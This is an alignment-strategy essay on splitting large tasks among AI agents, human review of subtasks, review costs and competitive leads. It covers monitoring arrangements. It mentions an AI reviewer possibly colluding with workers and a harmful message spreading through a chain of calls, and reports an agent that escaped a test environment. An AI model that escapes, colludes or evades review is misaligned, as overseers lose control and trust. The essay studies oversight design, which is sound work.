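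Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November came from a different kind of collaboration, in which a single expert set the direction for months and Claude supplied many of the steps. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes choosing to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the right place to try them. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, when it proposed, for example, how long a chain of mathematical transformations the argument needed.

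By contrast, OpenAI obtained most of the hundreds of results it released in October from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Expert guidance is therefore not always necessary. But a single prompt can start a long run or a large team, so the number of prompts is weak evidence of how the AI divided the work.

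### A known proof in 30,000 pieces

The best case for dividing a very large project comes from an existing proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude write a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

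Claude's agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, sometimes told them which part to do next.

In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed. The platform kept a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies, which agents used to choose their next task. It also stored each statement separately from its proof and described it in ordinary language, so that other agents could find and reuse it.

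This worked because a theorem is an unusually good interface between agents. An agent can use a theorem without knowing how another agent proved it, much as Hora could pick up a finished unit without thinking about its ten pieces. If an agent states a false theorem, Lean won't accept a proof of it. If the theorem is true but isn't what the project needs, the proof that relies on it will fail, and the agents can go back and change the theorem.

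Mathematicians had already done most of the decomposition, because Claude followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument. Finding the original proof was much less orderly. A reviewer found a serious gap in 1993, and Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. A new worker relying on notes could have done the same only if the notes had described the discarded approach in enough detail, before anyone knew it would be useful.

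The individual tasks were substantial. Claude wrote an average of about 200,000 tokens for each theorem it proved. The model was a research version roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. The project is strong evidence that many capable agents can build an enormous proof once they have a good outline and a shared record.

### Programs built from their manuals

Software projects can use a manual as the Fermat project used a published proof. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude recreate ten standard Linux programs, including the search tool grep, without looking at the originals' code or running the originals. A main agent first turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests. It then designed the program, while a critic looked for contradictions and missing requirements. Where the manual was unclear,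 the main agent suggested a solution and a person decided.

The main agent had the program written one feature at a time and often gave independent features to new subagents. Each subagent received only the instructions and code it needed. The agents kept fixing the program until it passed all the tests.

The researchers then tested both the programs and the standard versions written by people with random or deliberately varied input, a method called fuzz testing. Claude's programs were typically as reliable as the standard versions, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to get stuck, for instance in an endless loop.

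This is close to the division of work that Drexler and Ought recommend, with written plans, separate roles and narrow tasks. But the integrator was Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model the researchers could get, with a million-token context window. It used cheaper models for simple jobs such as fetching a manual page. When the researchers reduced how much it could think, the results became noticeably worse, especially on complex coding and debugging. They also stress that the work needed careful human supervision, and they couldn't rule out that Claude had learned something about the original programs in training.

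### Checking the finished product

The proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof whether it came from one person, one superhuman agent or 10,000 limited agents. A test suite likewise runs the same way on a program no matter who wrote it. Both can check the whole product of strong agents, which is very different from assembling that product from the work of weak agents, with people approving every step.

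This kind of checking can verify work that nobody has read. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, because versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed it the next day. According to Torres, the community's checks covered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed: whether the formal statement matches the original problem, whether the code runs in Lean without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

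A real weakness of machine checking is that the formal statement may not match the theorem the paper claims. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's October release, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Lean can check millions of proof steps, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the right one.

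Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem in December shows how thorough such a check can be. The problem asks whether every suitably well-behaved operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The Lean version has only 3,753 lines, though finding a short proof can still take an enormous search.

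Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample*, rebuilt the proof from its source files without running any of Anthropic's scripts, then ran it through three separate checkers. The auditors confirmed that the formal definitions described a Hilbert space, since counterexamples were already known in more general spaces. They also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which made it false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof.

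Software tests can't give the same assurance. The agents that recreated grep wrote most of their tests from their own reading of the manual, so they could have built the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests. Fuzz testing finds crashes and hangs, but it wouldn't detect a program that sends private files to a stranger while it searches. This is another example of Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem. A proof largely avoids the problem because people can use the theorem without giving the proof any power to act.

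Checking a finished proof, even perfectly, doesn't show how an agent found it. Lean doesn't record, for example, whether the agent tried to break into another computer first. In Mowshowitz's post, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. A final test therefore makes it easier to develop strong agents, while the case for decomposition depends on needing only limited ones. A method for aligning an AI much more capable than people also has no accepted formal statement for Lean to check, so the project would still need some other reason to trust the result.

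### What a run with weak agents could establish

Some evidence suggests that a team of AI agents can make up for a modest difference in ability between models. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) divides research-level physics problems among subagents. It raised Kimi K2.6's score on a physics benchmark from 8.0% to 21.4%, above the 17.7% that Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without it. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.6% to 15.7%, still below Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without the system. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31.4% with the system, so it remained ahead when all three models had the same help.

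A more direct experiment would start with a result that strong agents have already obtained, such as the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Researchers would choose a weaker model that fails to find the proof alone, even with as much total computation as a team of its copies will get. Its training would have to end before the proof was published, and it could have no access to later papers. Each call might last fifteen minutes and leave only a short note. The same weak model, under the same limits, would have to choose the subtasks and combine the results.

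If that team found the proof, it would be impressive evidence that splitting up work can produce an insight none of the workers could reach alone. If the team failed, researchers could replace only the integrator with a strong model and try again. If the team then succeeded, the integrator was probably doing the part that nobody had managed to divide, and it would need the closest supervision.

They could also give the strong model every role but keep the fifteen-minute limit. If that worked, it would suggest that long, continuous runs aren't necessary, although the workers still wouldn't be weak in Yudkowsky's sense.

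One failed run would prove little, because there might be a better way to divide the work. It would help to repeat the experiment on a range of problems, including the Fermat project both with and without the published outline. If weak agents could follow the outline but not come up with their own, they would be useful for carrying out a plan to end the acute risk period, but someone else would have to devise it.

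## Humans joining narrow AI tools in scientific design

If the integrator's work is the hardest part to give to a limited AI, people could do it themselves. They would keep the whole problem in mind, decide what each part is for, and use narrow AI tools for searches and calculations they can't manage alone. This has a safety advantage over most other ways of dividing the work. A program that only ranks genes or draws molecules is weak in Yudkowsky's sense, since it couldn't take over anything even if it malfunctioned. A person could still misuse it. Drexler also leaves strategic decisions to people, but in his scheme AI services do much of the work of combining results.

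Drug designers already work roughly this way, and one of their projects has reached the last stage of human trials.

### How people and software designed rentosertib

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine developed it.

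People chose the disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), for which existing drugs only slow the damage. They gave PandaOmics, Insilico's software for finding drug targets, measurements of gene activity and other molecular data from patients' tissue. Several models in the software ranked genes using these data along with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications. The team set the software to keep only kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) that a small molecule could block and that were fairly new as targets. TNIK, a kinase nobody had studied as a target for treating IPF, ranked first among the five leading candidates.

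Preferring a new target was risky. Ren and colleagues note that a wrong target may not fail until phase II trials years later, which makes large drug companies cautious. A cautious company could have run the same software without filtering for new targets and ended up with a different one.

The next step is to find the target's shape. Many projects predict it with Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold, but other researchers had already measured TNIK's structure in crystals. The team chose to block the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the molecule that fuels its reactions, which is an established way to stop a kinase. They required every candidate to form a bond at a particular point in the pocket. They also favoured molecules that filled a cavity further back, which differs more between kinases, so that the drug would affect fewer other kinases.

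Chemistry42, Insilico's molecule-design software, then ran 30 generative models at once and shared each model's structures and scores with the others. The team picked compounds that were new, had suitable properties and looked practical to make. The first compounds that chemists made and tested bound tightly to TNIK but would have been poor drugs, because liver enzymes broke them down quickly and they hardly dissolved. Somebody had to recognise that fixing these faults mattered more than tighter binding. The next stage of design concentrated on the faults and produced rentosertib.

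The drug reduced scarring in mice and rats, and 78 healthy volunteers then took part in a first safety trial. Researchers and ethics committees, not software, decided whether the results in animals justified giving the drug to people. Doctors, regulators and patients will also have to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for easier breathing. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver toxicity in the first trial with patients.

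That trial split 71 people at 22 hospitals and clinics in China into four groups. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. Each average comes from only about 18 people. The phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, which should be enough to show whether the benefit is real.

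| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| About 18 months later | The company selects rentosertib for development |
| 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the results from 71 patients |
| July 2026 | Insilico announces the start of the phase III trial |
| November 2028 | The last patient joins (planned) |
| December 2029 | First phase III results (planned) |
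| September 2030 | Approval (hoped for) |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI speeds up the work before human trials, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The design stage takes up about 14% of the timeline to approval, so even if that stage had taken no time, approval would come only 18 months sooner.

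People made fairly few decisions in this project, but those decisions determined what the software searched for. They also knew the stages before they started. Drug companies had long followed the same sequence of target, compound, animal test and human trial, and Insilico could build a tool for each early stage because everyone agreed on what that stage had to produce.

### Systems that take over more of the integration

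In the Virtual Lab, AI agents chose the stages themselves. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes its structure, in which a language model acts as the principal investigator and leads a team of specialist agents. A human researcher gives general guidance. The agents devised a way to redesign nanobodies, which are small antibodies, to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Their method combined existing tools, including a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together. They produced 92 designs, which people made and tested. Two bound better to a recent variant and still bound strongly to the original virus.

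The individual tools were as narrow as Insilico's, but a general language model acted as the integrator, choosing and connecting them. People set the goal and tested whether the nanobodies worked.

Google's Co-Scientist works at an earlier stage, proposing hypotheses for scientists to test. Its agents generate ideas, criticise them, compare them in tournaments and refine the winners. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used it to search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists then used their knowledge of the disease to choose five of the 30 highest-ranked suggestions for laboratory testing. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells or stopped them growing.

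One of the three, binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in most of the cell lines. But in an earlier trial it had done little by itself for patients whose AML had resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet had any treatment, and tests on cells in a dish can't show whether that would help.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous evidence of working against AML, and specialists again chose which to test. One of the three tested, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The concentration needed to halve survival was 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive leukaemia cells, compared with 180 in control cells without leukaemia. However, two of the other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, so the drug harmed the control cells at lower concentrations than those cancers.

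In a separate project on liver scarring, specialists picked three of Co-Scientist's suggested targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown miniature livers. Co-Scientist also took two days to propose an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The explanation matched a discovery that microbiologists had made but not yet published. This result is impressive, but the microbiologists had supplied the question and already knew it had an interesting answer.

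These success rates don't show how much the system added to the specialists' own judgement. To find out, researchers would have to run the same cell tests on drugs that specialists chose without it. Experts also ranked the system's answers to 11 research problems against those of three ordinary models. Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

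Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, analyses laboratory results and uses them to suggest the next experiment. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts who examined the same raw data confirmed its conclusions. Stuff reports that Robin found two promising drugs, but that its analysis agent relied heavily on prompts written by people. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both Robin and Co-Scientist mostly tested simple hypotheses that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. A plan to end the acute risk period would have many more parts that have to fit together.

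Later in 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues, in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor. Co-Scientist designed a safe way to grow a thin layered material, and the reactor produced a material with a similar structure to the intended one. The researchers had not yet confirmed how its atoms were arranged, so people still had to establish what the reactor had made. People likewise start the project and judge the final result in every automated research system that *Position* (2026) reviews.

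### Measuring what a human integrator adds

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compared the DiscoveryAgent system with and without a human in charge. The system works in rounds. In each round, a director agent investigates a single hypothesis by sending jobs to agents that search the literature, write code or analyse data. Between rounds, a scientist can choose, change or replace the next hypothesis.

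The task was to build a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins. Across 217 sets of laboratory measurements, the model the system built with a scientist's guidance had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measurements, where 1 would be perfect. The model it built without a scientist reached 0.531. The scientist, who had experience with protein models, steered the system towards learning directly from measured mutations, while the unguided system combined the scores of existing models.

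The guided model did better on 134 of the 217 sets, so it was probably the better model. This is weaker evidence that guidance helps in general, because the test compared one guided run with one unguided run, and two unguided runs might also have differed by 0.02. The result suggests that the benefit was small. On another task, classifying stars that vary in brightness, the system working alone beat a model built on features experts designed by hand.

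In a longer project, an astronomer guided the system through 16 rounds of work on estimating galaxy distances from images and brightness measurements, and the system trained 190 versions of its models. Several ideas made little difference separately, so in the last round the astronomer told it to combine the best of them. The final model identified nearby galaxies better than an earlier specialist model. This project is closer to the proposal for human integrators, since the astronomer kept track of the overall findings while the agents did the individual studies.

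Expert guidance has also worked outside the natural sciences. Queen and colleagues describe how an economist used the system to study home insurance in Florida, where premiums rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the share of income spent on it rose from 4.9% to 6.6% for the poorest quarter of households and from 1.0% to 1.2% for the richest quarter. Other economists would have to check the data and analysis themselves, because nobody can score a finding like this against known answers, as the astronomer could with galaxy distances.

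### Whether non-experts can get expert work from a model

Experts led all these projects. Nobody is yet an expert in aligning AI much more capable than people, so it matters whether non-experts can also direct a model that knows more than they do.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed studying this by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one that knows less than the model about some task and one that knows more. The less knowledgeable group tries to get the model to produce work as good as the experts'. For example, people without medical training might try to get a model to give advice that doctors would approve of. The doctors don't help, but they judge the advice at the end. If the non-experts find a method that works, people could try it on models that know more than any expert.

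Wentworth expected this to fail, and he originally used the contract example to argue against it. In that example, the business owner is the non-expert, the lawyer is the model, and the target is the contract the owner would write with legal training. He added the case of an honest mortgage salesman who wants to give customers the best loan but doesn't know enough about their lives. Cotra thought researchers had put too little effort into the problem to know how hard it was. Wentworth replied that people had been trying to solve problems like it for centuries.

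Shah suggested that the owner could study the relevant law for a year before judging the contract. This is usually impractical for a person, but it might be possible with AI if many short consultations could replace the year of study, which depends on whether the judgement can be divided. Cotra illustrated such a division with the choice of where to buy a house. One copy of a person could check safety in one neighbourhood, another could check prices there, and others could combine the reports and compare neighbourhoods. This seems reasonable for houses because the buyer already knows what to look for, but the owner may not know which clause of the contract to ask about.

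Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple form of sandwiching in 2022. Participants used an unreliable chatbot to answer exam questions on specialised subjects and questions about stories they didn't have time to read. They did considerably better than the chatbot alone or people working without it, but worse than experts. The result is encouraging but doesn't refute Wentworth, because his prediction was about matching the expert. The participants also had multiple-choice questions, while a client reading a contract has no list of possible answers to choose from.

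Queen and colleagues ran a test that is closer to supervising a research project. They gave eight people a paper describing one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, with errors deliberately inserted. All eight had an hour and could read the code. Four could also question an audit agent, an AI with access to the full record of the project. Those four found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, while the others averaged 0.25. One participant also noticed a mistake by the audit agent, which withdrew its claim when the participant pointed to a figure in the paper.

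With only four people in each group, the exact ratio means little, but the difference is large and shows that people can check much more with an AI's help. However, they were looking for places where the paper didn't match the records, and a paper can accurately describe a project that is based on a bad idea.

### When people understand too little or add too little

A human integrator has to understand the parts well enough to notice when they don't fit. Someone who knew only about binding would have accepted Insilico's first compounds. Some of this understanding is tacit, so a written summary from each tool may not fully convey it. If the tools become much better than their users, people will increasingly have to accept results they can't explain and rely on tests of the finished product.

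The other danger is that the tools become so good that people no longer improve on them. In computer-assisted chess, this had largely happened by about 2007. Suppose a tool gets 90 out of 100 decisions right, and a person overrules it 15 times, correcting six mistakes but replacing nine good choices with bad ones. The number of right decisions falls to 87. Once the tool gets 98 right, there are only two mistakes left to correct, so a person who corrects both but spoils three good choices still makes the result worse.

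Chess players could see this happening because every game had a result. In drug development, the results of a choice may take ten years to appear, so a company could unknowingly keep reviewers who make its drugs worse or dismiss reviewers who were preventing disasters. Chess also has a fixed goal, whereas in drug development somebody must decide how much liver damage is acceptable in exchange for easier breathing, however well software predicts the damage.

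A human reviewer who makes designs slightly worse might still be well worth keeping as a safeguard if they would stop an obviously dangerous one. But they can do that only if they understand the design, so improving the tools can weaken both reasons for including a person, which are to improve the work and to catch dangers.

### A task that no human team has planned

People could probably do the integrator's work for some parts of a plan to end the acute risk period. Engineers have designed secure hardware before, so they know roughly what stages designing the tamper-proof chip monitor would involve and how to test each part. They could use narrow tools to search for materials and circuits, as Insilico did for molecules.

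Designing a method for aligning AI much more capable than people is different because nobody knows what the stages are. A team can't specify a tool for choosing the target if it doesn't know what counts as a target. The team could ask a general model to propose the stages, as the Virtual Lab did, but then an AI would be doing the integration, and the plan would lose the safety advantage of using only narrow tools.

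Drug developers also get by with a poorer understanding of the whole problem than their success suggests. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier targets for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which experts had thought promising, failed to produce effective treatments. Researchers discovered those mistakes through trials and could then try another target.

In the leukaemia experiments, specialists chose eight drugs from Co-Scientist's suggestions, and four had a clear effect on the cells. Half is a good success rate for choosing experiments, because a failure does little harm and shows up in the laboratory. People choosing a plan they can carry out only once would need a much higher success rate, and they would have no laboratory result to correct them first.

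## The cost in money and time, and competition

Keeping people in a project as integrators and reviewers slows it down, and a less careful rival may not wait. Dividing the work also takes more computation, human checking and time. A laboratory can usually buy more computation, but qualified reviewers are harder to find. Elapsed time matters most in a race, and more money or staff cannot always reduce it.

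### Reviewing a million subtasks

In the example of the million subtasks, reviewers needed half an hour for each document. Suppose better tools and shorter documents cut this to five minutes. The reviews would then take about 83,000 hours, or 42 working years. A thousand reviewers could finish in about two working weeks if no subtask depended on another. At $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $8.3 million. A leading developer could easily afford this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a collection of short reports by the research group Epoch AI.

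It could probably afford the computation too. In the Fermat project, Claude wrote about 200,000 tokens for each theorem it proved. A million subtasks of that size would take 200 billion tokens, about 1.5 times what OpenAI's agents wrote in 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Using as much voting as worked for the Towers of Hanoi would triple this to 600 billion tokens, which those agents would take about 17 days to write at the same speed.

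Review time becomes a problem when subtasks depend on one another. If 100,000 of them form a chain, with each call needing the approved result of the one before, reviewing them all takes 8,333 hours. That is 347 days if reviewers work in shifts around the clock, and more than four years if they keep office hours. Extra reviewers can't shorten this, because each result is produced only after the previous one is approved.

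Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue that slow human overseers would lose out, describes this limit. If a fraction *f* of the work must happen in sequence and *N* workers share the rest, the work goes faster than with one worker by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*).

The factor stays below 1/*f* however large *N* becomes. Here *f* is 0.1, so no number of reviewers can work more than ten times as fast as one. A hundred reviewers would need about 378 days, and a thousand would need about 350.

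The formula assumes that the chain and the other work happen at different times. If they can overlap, nine reviewers could get through the other 900,000 documents while a tenth followed the chain. Ten reviewers on duty at all hours, which would take about 44 people working in shifts, would therefore finish as soon as a thousand reviewers would. The length of the chain matters far more than the number of subtasks. If only 1,000 subtasks had to follow one another, reviewing them would take three and a half days.

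### Checking less, or letting AI check

A laboratory could also change how it reviews the chain. The table compares five arrangements, assuming that each call takes 30 seconds to produce its document and that people work in shifts.

| Arrangement | Human review for the whole project | Time to complete the chain |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 35 days |
| People approve every result before the next call | 83,000 hours | 382 days |
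| People approve a random tenth of the results | 8,300 hours | 69 days |
| People review every result while later calls continue | A little over 83,000 hours | 39 days |
| AI reviews every result and people review the 1% it flags | 830 hours | 44 days |

Reviewing a sample shows roughly how common mistakes are. If people check 3,000 random results, which takes 250 hours, and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 results are faulty. But that still allows for up to about 1,000 faulty results in the whole project. If only one result is dangerous, a reviewer who reads a random tenth will miss it nine times out of ten. Sampling is reasonable for subtasks whose mistakes will show up in a later test, but not for those where a single mistake could be disastrous.

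Letting later calls continue during each review saves almost as much time without skipping any reviews. While a reviewer spends five minutes on one result, the chain gets ten steps ahead. If the reviewer rejects the result, the project discards those steps and tries again. Even if reviewers reject one result in 100, the lost time totals less than four days. But the laboratory gives up the rule that no call may read a result before a person approves it. A harmful message could then influence ten more calls, and discarding their documents would undo its effects only if those calls could affect nothing else. The method also can't cover steps that are hard to reverse, such as an experiment on a patient.

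The AI reviewer in the table takes five seconds per result. Its main weakness is that it may share the workers' blind spots or collude with them. If 100 of the million results are dangerous and the AI has an independent 99% chance of noticing each, it has only a 37% chance of noticing them all. People would need to check some of the results it approved as well as those it flagged, so they would again be relying on a sample.

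None of these arrangements shortens the integrator's final judgement, which can't begin until the work is finished. If judging whether the assembled method is sound takes six months, the project takes six months longer.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team of agents may beat a single agent just because it uses more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies to separate this effect from the benefits of working together. The weakest test compares the team with one answer from a single agent. A fairer test compares it with the most common answer from several independent attempts by that agent. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of the 318 cases that allowed both tests, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the most common answer.

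In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the same agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate added cost and lowered accuracy.

Across 474 comparisons with votes or with single agents on a controlled budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and in 74% of them they scored no higher. Only 114 of these limited both sides' use of some resource, such as thinking tokens or the number of attempts, and there the average gap was 1.2 points. The benchmarks included software repairs, command-line work and questions that need several facts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the nine aren't a fair sample of the field. They also include the work of Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues,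 and Jwalapuram and colleagues, so much of this evidence is not new.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment that resembles a project in which each call sees only part of the problem. Five agents running Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the facts that had not been given to the whole group. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, got all 50 questions right with the full evidence and none when the evidence was split.

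Stronger models might share what they know more reliably, but the experiment shows how much worse the results can be when the workers don't see the whole problem. Agreement can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. On difficult exam questions that every agent could read in full, the debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately.

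*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026) tested a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, all using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. One automatic search improved the team's instructions and another improved a single agent's, and each search was allowed the same total number of model calls. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent used 18.0.

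The search had left the planner's and critic's instructions empty, so nearly all the improvement came from better instructions for the executor. On 80 online shopping tasks, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could also be chance. Both kinds of task took at most 30 steps, and a planner has more to contribute to a project that lasts months. The study shows that adding roles to a small model can nearly double the cost for little benefit, but it doesn't show that this must happen with more capable models.

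A theory published in January 2026 helps explain when a team should win. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, consider agents that answer yes-or-no questions only slightly better than chance. If one agent gets *x* times as much computation, its lead over chance grows in proportion to *x*^*β*. If *N* agents vote in a tree, their combined lead grows in proportion to *N*^*s*. When they share a fixed budget, each agent gets 1/*N* of the computation, so the team's lead is proportional to

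*N*^*s* × (1/*N*)^*β* = *N*^(*s* − *β*).

Adding agents therefore helps only if *s* is greater than *β*, that is, if organisation improves results faster than thinking for longer does.

Suppose there is enough computation for nine basic attempts, each right 52% of the time. If three agents vote independently, the majority's lead over chance is 1.5 times that of a single voter. Two levels of such votes combine all nine attempts and multiply the lead by 2.25, so the team is right 54.5% of the time. A single agent could instead think nine times as long. If *β* is 0.5, that agent's lead triples and it is right 56% of the time. If *β* is 0.2, it is right about 53.1% of the time, less often than the team.

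Poor communication can make the team less accurate than any of its members. If each message preserves only 60% of the lead, each level multiplies the lead by 0.9 instead of 1.5. The team is then right 51.6% of the time, and further levels bring it closer to chance. Shared errors also reduce the gain. A single agent that could read all nine votes would do slightly better than the tree, so the tree is useful mainly when there are too many messages for one agent to read. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations, and nobody has measured *s* and *β* for a large research project.

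All three studies measure performance, not safety. None tested whether people could find a harmful result more easily in a team's work than in a single agent's. A laboratory might accept lower accuracy or higher costs for that advantage, but the results suggest that it should budget for decomposition rather than expect a team to save computation, especially if it hides information from the workers.

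### How much overhead a lead can absorb

Christiano wanted safe methods to be competitive, meaning that AI built with them should be nearly as efficient and capable as AI built without them. Developers might voluntarily accept a method that adds 10% to their costs, but companies that use one that multiplies their costs by ten will lose business to those that don't, unless a law or agreement binds nearly all of them. Distillation was meant to keep costs down, but a project that keeps running the whole tree of subtasks loses that saving.

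A developer can accept more overhead in a plan to end the acute risk period, because it has to stay ahead of its rivals only until the plan succeeds. Suppose a careful developer can start the chain of 100,000 subtasks as soon as its models are good enough, and a rival could build something dangerous with models of the same quality. The developer then has to finish the chain within its lead over that rival.

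There is no good measure of that lead. As a rough guide, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. With a lead of six and a half months, a developer that waited for people to approve every result would finish about six months too late. If later calls continued during the reviews, the developer could do the same amount of human checking and finish with about five months to spare.

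The real lead could be much shorter, since the closest rival is probably another leading laboratory. It could also be longer if the developer has strong models it hasn't released. Leads may shrink quickly as AI takes over more of the research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

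### More agents, but not more reviewers

According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, a project that needs three times as much computation would take the same share of the world's capacity about nine months later. This growth makes a project of fixed size feasible, but rivals get more capacity too, so using an inefficient method is still a disadvantage.

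Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. Even ten million agents could attempt each of the million subtasks ten times at once, if the subtasks were independent. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of any given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology.

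Prices for the best models could still rise for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns of a likely compute shortage, particularly for agents that work with long texts. Splitting the work might help, since short calls with short notes need less of the scarce capacity, but only if extra calls and messages don't use up the capacity saved.

Human review is the part of this approach that doesn't scale. If the number of calls grew 4.6-fold each year and people still spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 383,000 hours after one year and 1.8 million hours, or nearly 900 working years, after two. A laboratory that wants to use all its agents will have a strong incentive to let AI do most of the checking, even if it began with a rule that people would check everything.

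### What agreed limits would change

An agreement among developers could provide more time than any improvement in efficiency. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed one on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful laboratories would fall behind. It reports that it suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from a test environment.

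If such a limit held for six months and stopped every rival from building anything dangerous, it would add six months to a developer's lead of six and a half. That would be about enough time for people to approve every result in the chain before the next call, with no time for delays. If the agreement lasted several years, the developer would also have time to judge the whole method carefully. Christiano's efficiency requirement would matter less while the agreement held.

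This works only if the limit is low enough to prevent dangerous AI and high enough to allow models that can do the project. Yudkowsky thinks there is almost no range of limits that meets both conditions, while Shah expected the range might be wide enough. Decomposition could widen it if a team of permitted models could do work that none of them could do alone.

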